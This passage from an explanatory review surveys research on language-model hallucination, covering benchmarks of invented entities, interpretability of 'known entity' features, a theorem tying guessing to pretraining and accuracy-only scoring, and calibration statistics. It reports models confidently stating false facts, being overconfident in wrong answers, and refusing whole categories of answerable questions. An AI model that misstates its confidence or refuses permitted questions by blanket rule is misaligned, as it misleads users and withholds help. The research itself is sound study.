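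Software then sorts the responses into three groups. A small language model picks out the "abstained" responses, including refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance. The software compares every other response with the subject's Wikipedia description. If the two are similar enough in meaning and wording, it labels the response "aligned", which means the model has probably recognised the subject. Otherwise, it labels the response "hallucinated". Aligned responses are then checked for the three facts, and an omission counts as an error. The comparison with Wikipedia matched human judgement in just under 80% of cases, so small differences between models mean little.

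People are among the most common entries in Wikidata, so giving priority to rarer types reduces the share of questions about people. The paper's text doesn't give a percentage for people, and the results also cover businesses, albums and paintings.

Each of the 25 models answered 1,500 questions. These are seven of them, with some columns recalculated from the published rates:

| Model | Declined | Recognised the subject | Hallucinated | Hallucinated when answering |
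|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 38.8% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% | 38.8% | 58.7% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 83% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 89% | 11% | 11% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024, recognised the subject equally often. Gemma's hallucination rate was 28.7 percentage points higher, and Llama declined more questions by the same margin. Their knowledge was similarly limited, since each got roughly half of the requested facts wrong about the subjects it recognised.

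*KGHaluBench* gives Llama an accuracy of 29% and Gemma 20%. It awards three points for three correct facts and one point for declining to answer. Without the point for declining, both models would score between 18% and 19%. Under the actual scoring, a program that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models.

GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20b each declined about half the questions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote error-free biographies of Monperrus, but gpt-oss-20b made more errors about him than any other model, so declining often does not prove good judgement. When gpt-oss-20b did answer a question, half of its answers described the wrong thing, compared with 8% for GPT-5 mini.

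GPT-5 mini hallucinated about half as often as GPT-5 over all questions, although their hallucination rates were nearly equal on the questions they answered. GPT-5 recognised almost twice as many subjects.

### Impossible meetings and invented things

If a question is about an invented person, the tester needs no reference answer, because any details the model gives about that person are false. Every answer is an error, so the overall error rate equals coverage, the share of questions the model answers rather than declines.

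Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, used real people and invented only their meetings. From a list of 400 historical figures they drew 1,500 pairs whose lives did not overlap, and asked models to describe the "famous meeting" between, for example, Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They also asked the same models for biographies of 682 people from the FActScore set:

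| Model | Described an impossible meeting | Wrote a biography | Unsupported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 95% | 13% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0% | 65% | 34% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0% | 98% | 35% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 95% | 51% |
| Llama-2 13B | 27% | 100% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 87% | 72% | 61% |

Four models have a hallucination rate of zero on the impossible meetings, but 13% to 51% of the claims in their biographies are unsupported, so a zero on the meetings doesn't carry over to ordinary questions about people. The zeros are also inexact. They are rounded, so each model could have invented up to seven meetings, and the language model's grades matched those of human markers on only 83% of a sample.

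The test mostly measures whether a model will contradict the user. Watt and Nietzsche are famous, and a model with roughly correct dates for them has enough information to reject the claim that they met. A question about an obscure person instead tests whether the model can detect that it lacks information.

Ravichander and colleagues also took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and searched training text for their source. The two names in each meeting rarely occurred in the same document, so the models were probably not reproducing a story from their training text.

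Bang and colleagues asked models about things that don't exist. For the first set of questions, they mixed words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into 8,000 new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against reference databases. For the second, they had language models make up 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and discarded any name that turned up in a web search. The share of invented things that a model gave information about, averaged over the two sets, was 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, 42% for GPT-4o and 86% for Mistral 7B.

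GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products. This may be because there are so many real species and medicines that an unfamiliar name gives little cause for suspicion, which is also true of people's names.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a much larger set, with 62,411 invented terms and entities. They recombined parts of real names, which produced "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those that never occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. These are the shares of responses that did not abstain, for a subset of invented events, places and creative works:

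| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

The wording of a question strongly affects whether a model accepts that a nonexistent thing is real. When Jung and Gonen asked gpt-oss-20b directly whether such a thing existed, it wrongly accepted that it did 5% of the time. When they asked where the thing was, which presupposes that it exists, the model did so 80% of the time. Most questions about people, such as "Where was she born?", also presuppose that the person exists.

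Newer and larger models did not always do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions. Llama 3.3 70B explained the meaning of 24% of these invented entities, three times as many as the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

A response can also abstain and hallucinate at once. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that the grader had counted as abstentions and found false information in 11 of them. For example, a response from Qwen 3 8B correctly cast doubt on the Delta Air train crash, but then described a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%, but a count of abstentions misses all of these errors.

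Neither set contains invented people, and Jung and Gonen removed personal names from their source material. Invented people are harder to produce than invented species, because a tester can use a database to confirm that no animal is called Penapis lusitanica, but almost any believable name belongs to somebody. The tester would have to add a checkable detail, such as a seat in a parliament that publishes a list of its members.

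### Declining on real questions

A model that declines everything gets a perfect score on invented subjects. Its score therefore needs a comparison with real ones, which the tests by Bang and colleagues make possible. This table gives the share of questions that six of their 13 models declined:

| Model | Invented things | Real subjects, short questions | Real subjects, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
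| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 64% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 0.1% |

Across all 13 models, those that declined more of the questions about invented things also tended to decline more of the short questions about real subjects, with a correlation of about 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the real questions, so its high rate of declining invented ones is little evidence that it can spot inventions. Claude 3 Haiku declined real questions slightly more often than invented ones. GPT-4o accepted many more inventions than Llama 3.1 8B but was far more selective, with a rate of declining that was 54 percentage points higher for invented subjects than for real ones.

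Models look better on the long prompts, where even Claude 3 Haiku is selective about when it declines. These prompts are closer in form to the questions about invented things, since both ask for a description, but the long prompts leave out the more obscure pages. The short questions include details that a model may be right to decline to give, so both comparisons are imperfect.

*HALOGEN* has the advantage of asking about people in both tests, one requesting biographies of people in Wikipedia and the other asking about meetings that the dates make impossible. Llama-2 70B declined all the questions about meetings, but it also declined 35% of the biographies. Its result on the meetings may therefore reflect a general tendency to decline as much as any check on the dates. The older Alpaca 7B declined 28% of the biographies but still described 87% of the meetings, so a general tendency to decline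 doesn't alone explain every result.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented and real concepts when the questions were worded the same way. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, but the correlation was much stronger for rare concepts (0.78), which occur at most 15 times in the document collection, than for common ones (0.31). These figures come from 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, but they cover only eight models, so they are weaker evidence than 64 independent observations would be.

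If this holds for people, a model will answer questions about someone with one line on a university page much as it answers questions about someone who doesn't exist. That makes invented names a useful stand-in for private citizens, about whom a tester often has no reliable answers. It also means a test needs real names at several levels of fame, mixed with the invented ones, with every question worded identically. The tester can then take the share of invented people for whom a model declines to answer and subtract the same share for well-known real people, which gives a program that always declines a score of zero.

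### Familiar names inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how some strengthen or suppress others.

Researchers found a pathway in a language model that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question contains a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this pathway, so the model answers. With the unknown name Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses it and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed a question about Batkin, it replied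 that he plays chess.

In this account, a familiar name can switch off the default even if the model lacks the fact requested. The researchers traced one such error. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The features for familiar names were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

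That is good evidence about one prompt. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller open models. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs and tested what each model knew about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they calculated

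separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only for known names. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. The best features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

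To test whether these features cause the behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's internal state *x* while it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

Here *d* is the direction that represents the feature and α is the strength of the change. With the unknown-name feature strengthened, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. The same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature strengthened instead, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

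The unknown-name feature seems to work by interfering with recall. Attention heads, which are components of the model, normally carry facts associated with a name to the point where the model writes its answer. The feature weakens these heads' attention to the name.

This evidence is limited because the changes were about twice as large as the internal state itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But a forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found entity features in the same model with a different tool. Those features were spread over layers 4 to 10, while Ferrando and colleagues had found the clearest separation around layer 9.

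Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer even when their internal state contains signs that they shouldn't. They studied ten open models and compared two scores that a model calculates just before it writes its first word:

margin = highest score of any word that would begin an answer − highest score of any word that would begin an abstention

The model is predicted to answer if the margin is zero or more, and to abstain if it is negative. This prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases. The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could identify which ones push towards answering and which towards abstaining. This "circuit" contained a median of 5.2% of the components.

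The components that favour answering tend to act first. Over roughly the first 80% of the layers, the total moves towards an answer, even when the model eventually abstains. The components that favour abstention mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse this. The margin still favoured answering on 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of components by a factor of up to three. Amplifying the abstention components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models hallucinated less mostly because they answered fewer questions of both kinds.

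A small program that read the components' individual contributions cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. The models evidently contained information about which questions they could answer, but their final scores reflected it poorly.

These results appear to conflict with Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default and a familiar name overrides it, whereas in the ten open models the push to answer comes first. The difference may come from the models or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing or misleading, not questions about unfamiliar names. They also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most biographical errors.

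### Half-familiar names

If familiarity with a name switches off a model's default of declining to answer, hallucinations should be most common when the name is familiar but the model has little information about the person. The model would have the facts about famous people and would decline to answer about unfamiliar ones, but for those in between it would answer and have to guess.

As people become more obscure, coverage falls and the error rate when answering rises, so the overall error rate, which is the product of the two, can be highest in the middle. These figures are invented:

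| Name | Coverage | Error rate when answering | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Half-familiar | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Unknown | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The prediction applies only to models that often decline when a name is unfamiliar. For a model such as Mistral 7B, which treats most invented people as real, the overall error rate should keep rising as the people become more obscure.

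*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) shows how hallucination rates vary with a subject's obscurity when a model doesn't abstain. It sorted Llama-3-8B's responses into correct recall and two kinds of hallucination, and grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. Hallucinations made up 95% of responses about the least viewed subjects and 48% of those about the most viewed. But hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject rose from 1% of responses for the least viewed to 14% for the most viewed. Inside the model these look much like the recall of a true fact, so a signal based on familiarity would probably not prevent them. The Karpathy error fits this pattern of drawing on a real association, since the paper was at least in his field.

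Results from *KGHaluBench* also fit the prediction. The ten proprietary models it tested described the wrong subject in an average of 13% of their answers. When they described the right subject, they still missed about 29% of the requested facts. Some of those were omissions, but the models could plainly identify many subjects without being able to supply their details. Monperrus may well be such a subject for the models that correctly identified him as a software professor but invented his supervisor or his awards.

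Almost no studies directly test how models respond to half-familiar names. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. Bang and colleagues compared invented businesses and events in places that books mention rarely, sometimes or often. They report the lowest hallucination rate for the middle group but then explain why models hallucinate more in that group, so one of these statements must be wrong. In any case, they varied the fame of the place, not of the business or event.

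Bang and colleagues' short questions come closer to testing the prediction, because the results give the rates of both declined questions and errors at each level of prominence. But the two rates are reported separately, and some of the questions are not about people. FActScore covers people at different levels of fame but leaves out abstentions. For now, the prediction rests on a plausible mechanism and one traced example. A tester could check it by asking for the same fact about several hundred real people, from heads of state to private citizens, and plotting the overall error rate against fame.

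### Refusals that follow a rule

Some models decline whole categories of question, even ones they could answer correctly. The Gemma 2 models that Bang and colleagues tested gave no information about invented medicines, but they also declined to give information about real ones, so their refusals don't show that they can tell the two apart.

A privacy policy can also lower a model's error rate on questions about people. A developer could go further than OpenAI's rule on home addresses and make a model refuse all questions about private individuals. On a test of 100 private individuals, that model would give 100 refusals and have an overall error rate of 0%, whether it knew all the answers or none.

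A mixed test would be misleading in a less obvious way. If it had 60 private individuals and 40 public figures, and the model declined to answer about all the private individuals and got 10 of the public figures wrong, the overall error rate would be 10% even though a quarter of the model's answers were false. Adding 100 more private individuals would halve the rate to 5% without any change to the model.

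A policy of refusing to discuss private individuals would also spoil a test with invented names. A name that occurs nowhere in the training text looks like the name of a private individual, so the model would refuse to discuss any invented person. The tester might mistake these refusals for an ability to detect invented people.

The filter that reportedly kept certain names out of ChatGPT's replies in late 2024 followed an even simpler rule, which did not depend on what the model knew. It reduced the app's false statements about Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, to zero, but the model had not necessarily learned anything about him.

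For Hood, the filter was clearly better than the false story that he had gone to prison, and a privacy rule might have spared Arve Hjalmar Holmen the story about his sons. The zero error rates are real for anyone using the product, but they don't measure how often the model would be wrong if it answered.

Testers can check whether a rule caused a refusal by putting the answer in the question. They might state that Jonathan Zittrain directs the Berkman Klein Center and then ask who directs it. A model that declined because it lacked the fact should now answer, but a block on his name would still stop it. Comparing the stated reasons for refusals is less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues counted only responses that matched common phrases about missing information, which excludes refusals on safety grounds. But a refusal caused by a rule can still cite missing information, and ChatGPT's filter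 gave no reason.

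## Birthdays, calibration and stated penalties

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a date only if it knew. It guessed on all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These were all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature article that grew out of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such guesses to two causes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, which leads it to invent facts it has never seen. Most tests then give no credit for abstaining, so developers have little reason to discourage guessing. The researchers prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem and support the claim about tests with an argument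 about incentives and an experiment with four models.

### Generating and sorting statements

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates texts in proportion to those probabilities. To work out how often it will generate errors, Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a sorting task. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the sorting with a simple cut-off. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

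generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It is right to reject the 364 wrong dates but wrong to reject the true one, which makes up half of the sorting task, so its sorting error rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

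Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so sorting correct from incorrect spellings is easy and the theorem allows an error rate near zero. This is consistent with real models, which rarely misspell words but often invent dates.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off made the model fit its text better, training would already have made that adjustment.

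### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into a hallucination rate requires knowing how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count them directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing gives an estimate. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once, the method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be about someone new.

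A model can't have learned birthdays that are missing from its training text, and the number of birthdays that appear there exactly once indicates how many are missing. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may still have memorised all the birthdays that appear once.

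The exact version has several correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them that are one-off facts. For birthdays, 2/|E| is only about half a percentage point, but the term with *N* can be large. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the lower limit is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. With 10,000 examples the correction is about 90 points, so the theorem gives no useful limit at all.

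The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also proves that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. The model in the proof memorises every fact it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so for facts of this kind the share of one-off facts is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

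### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats facts as random and unrelated, with one correct answer and one way of writing it. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic, and expect higher error rates where it fails. A test about private citizens would ask about birthdays missing from the training text far more often than the theorem assumes, and a test about heads of state would ask about almost none. A model's score on a particular test therefore can't be predicted from the 20% figure.

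Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing references, even though the title of a book or paper usually appears many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

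An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is too large compared with the number of statements missing from it. Adding an assumption about the probability of the missing facts removes the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

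OpenAI says hallucination is unavoidable only for pretrained models, though the title of the 2023 paper suggests that it is unavoidable for all models. Developers train a model further before releasing it, which can teach it to abstain. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

The theorem allows for this through δ. If later training teaches a model to abstain on every birthday it hasn't seen, the model gives "I don't know" much more probability than the training text does, and δ grows enough to cancel the rest of the bound. In the theorem, calibration means agreement with the training text. A released model can be badly calibrated in that sense and still judge accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

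### SimpleQA and stated confidence

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short questions described at the start, to test whether later training has taught models to abstain at the right moments. They had annotators write questions that each had a single answer that would not change over time, so the annotators wrote "which city" instead of "where". One question is whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

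The annotators also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two annotators' answers agreed. Later versions of the test have tried to correct the few remaining faulty questions.

Because of this selection, SimpleQA's questions are much harder than the ones people usually ask, and its error rates are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. In 2024 GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong and left 35% unanswered. Its overall error rate was far lower than GPT-4o's, but it got 56% of the questions it answered wrong, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

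When Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers with higher confidence were more often right, and the larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. But all of them were right much less often than their stated confidence implied. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) used the same method for questions about software development and also found that accuracy rose with confidence and that every model was overconfident.

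Asking each question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a better guide to accuracy. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that frequency roughly matched the answer's accuracy, so an answer that came up 70 times out of 100 was right about 70% of the time.

### Withholding answers that don't repeat

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues used the same idea in an experiment on all 4,326 questions. A model answers each question twice, instead of 100 times, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't.

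The article's table gives each model's accuracy and net score, and subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the overall error rate. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check it is 0.71 − 0.43, or 28%. The other models' rates follow in the same way, give or take a point for rounding:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
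| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-5 with check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Grok 4 with check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

The exact model version is uncertain because the article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a copy of the instructions for the article's code, lists GPT-5.2.

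The check removed between two and four wrong answers for every right one. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but it lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who wanted to rank well on accuracy would leave the check out.

The check also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.5 had the second-lowest overall error rate without it and the highest with it. Claude was already leaving a third of the questions unanswered, which kept its overall error rate down even though the answers it gave were wrong almost as often as GPT-5's. It lost that advantage once the other models abstained too.

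### Telling the model the penalty

In the results so far, the models did not know how the testers would score them. Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with the scoring rule written into each question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), a threshold known as *t*. The rule is therefore to answer if more than *t* sure. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

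The experiment presented the penalty for wrong answers as a reward for abstaining, which gives the same incentive. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 converts these scores to 1, 0 and −3.

These are the average scores with a penalty of 1:

| | Rule hidden | Rule stated | Rule hidden, with check | Rule stated, with check |
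|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule alone improved every score, by as much as 20 points for Grok 4. The check alone did at least as well for three of the models and almost as well for Grok 4. Using both gave the best scores.

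With no penalty, the stated rule is that a model should always make its best guess. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% under this rule, so its ordinary accuracy score considerably understates how many questions it can answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues report that their check helps even here, by one or two points, but the check is different because abstaining has no benefit without a penalty. When its two answers disagree, the model picks the better one instead of withholding both.

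The same test reversed the order of two smaller OpenAI models:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, rule hidden | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule hidden | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 mini's figures also indicate that it abstained on questions it would nearly always have got wrong, although it still answered too many others. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about six more right, a success rate of 9% on the extra questions. When allowed to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered.

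### Why the scores fell below zero

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the check, even though the rule was stated. A program that always abstained would have beaten them. If *a* is the share of a model's answers that are right, its average score is

coverage × (a − (1 − a)L)

which is negative whenever *a* is below the threshold. A model that followed the rule and knew its own chances would give only answers with more than a 90% chance of being right when the penalty was 9, so more than 90% of them would be right. All four fell short of this, and of the 75% needed with a penalty of 3.

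In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. Faulty questions may explain a little of this apparent overconfidence. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 92% of the time may appear to be right only 89% of the time. But Kalai and colleagues describe the overconfidence as strong.

The check alone would not have raised every model's score above zero. With the rule hidden and a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro's score, calculated from the figures above, is −0.13 without the check (0.71 − 3 × 0.28) and 0.34 with it. With the check, GPT-5 scores about zero, and Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 still score below zero.

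### How a threshold produces zeros

A model that is perfectly calibrated and follows the rule can have almost any overall error rate, depending on the threshold. Suppose a tester asks such a model 100 questions about people. It has a 97% chance of being right on each of 15 questions, 80% on each of another 20, 55% on each of another 25 and 15% on each of the remaining 40.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong | Chance of no errors |
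|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 75% | 35 | 30.6 | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 60 | 44.3 | 15.7 | practically zero |
| 0% | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | practically zero |

The model knows the same facts in every row. With a threshold of 90%, it answers only 15 of the 100 questions, and the chance that all 15 answers are right is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%. If all 15 are right, the tester would report a hallucination rate of 0%. With no threshold, the same model would get about half of the questions wrong.

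The result at 90% reflects good judgement, and someone who needs reliable answers might well prefer it. But it is weak evidence of how accurate the answers are, because getting 15 out of 15 correct is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a more extreme case with real data. They put 2,000 trivia questions to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above 85%. Two answers passed and both were right, so the error rate when answering was 0%, with an upper limit of 78%. On 500 questions from another set, the same filter released one answer, which was wrong, giving an error rate of 100%.

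### Measuring calibration takes hundreds of answers

A threshold works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate, and a short test can't establish that. Testers measure calibration by sorting answers into bins according to confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A common summary is

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

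where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

Wei and colleagues grouped answers into 15 bins by stated confidence. If a test produced only 30 answers, spread evenly, each bin would contain two, and its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives two answers at 75% confidence. The chance that both are right is 9/16, that one is right 6/16, and that neither is right 1/16. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 25, 25 and 75 points respectively, so chance alone produces an average gap of 28 points, weighted by those chances. With 100 answers in the bin, the average gap would be only 3 or 4 points.

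Putting all high-confidence answers in a single bin helps only a little. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, the 95% Wilson interval for their accuracy runs from 60% to 98%, so the model could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. If 90 out of 100 are right, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. Filling 15 bins with 100 answers each takes 1,500 answers, or more if most answers fall into a few bins.

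Repeating the questions does not make up for having so few of them. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 replies, but only 30 most-frequent answers to mark as right or wrong. If a model often abstains, there are even fewer answers to count, and almost none at low confidence.

Even an exact calibration error would not be a hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, although it hallucinates on every question. If the model were always right but still stated 0% confidence, its calibration error would be 100%, although it would never hallucinate. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration errors above 70% for most models, but these don't show how often each model would give a false answer if it were free to abstain.

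### Whether the scoring is to blame

According to the incentive account, models guess when unsure because tests reward guessing. The claim about tests is sound, because if wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave very little.

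It is less clear that these tests make developers keep models that guess. The experiment shows that a useful check lowers accuracy, but not that any company rejected one for this reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than o4-mini's. Kalai and colleagues can reply that companies still advertise accuracy, and they cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 as an example. These points can both be true, since the emphasis on accuracy may discourage companies from releasing models that guess less without stopping them entirely.

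Earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues give more direct evidence. They trained three small or mid-sized models with a reward that counted only right answers, and again with one that also penalised wrong answers. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, with a penalty for errors. The models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Rewarding only accuracy in training does seem to teach models to guess, though this doesn't establish how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from the same cause.

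*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families, given SimpleQA's confidence prompt, consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Their confidence was close to zero almost only when they had already said they didn't know, so the percentage added little. A penalty for guessing can't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because the model doesn't rate that answer as a guess.

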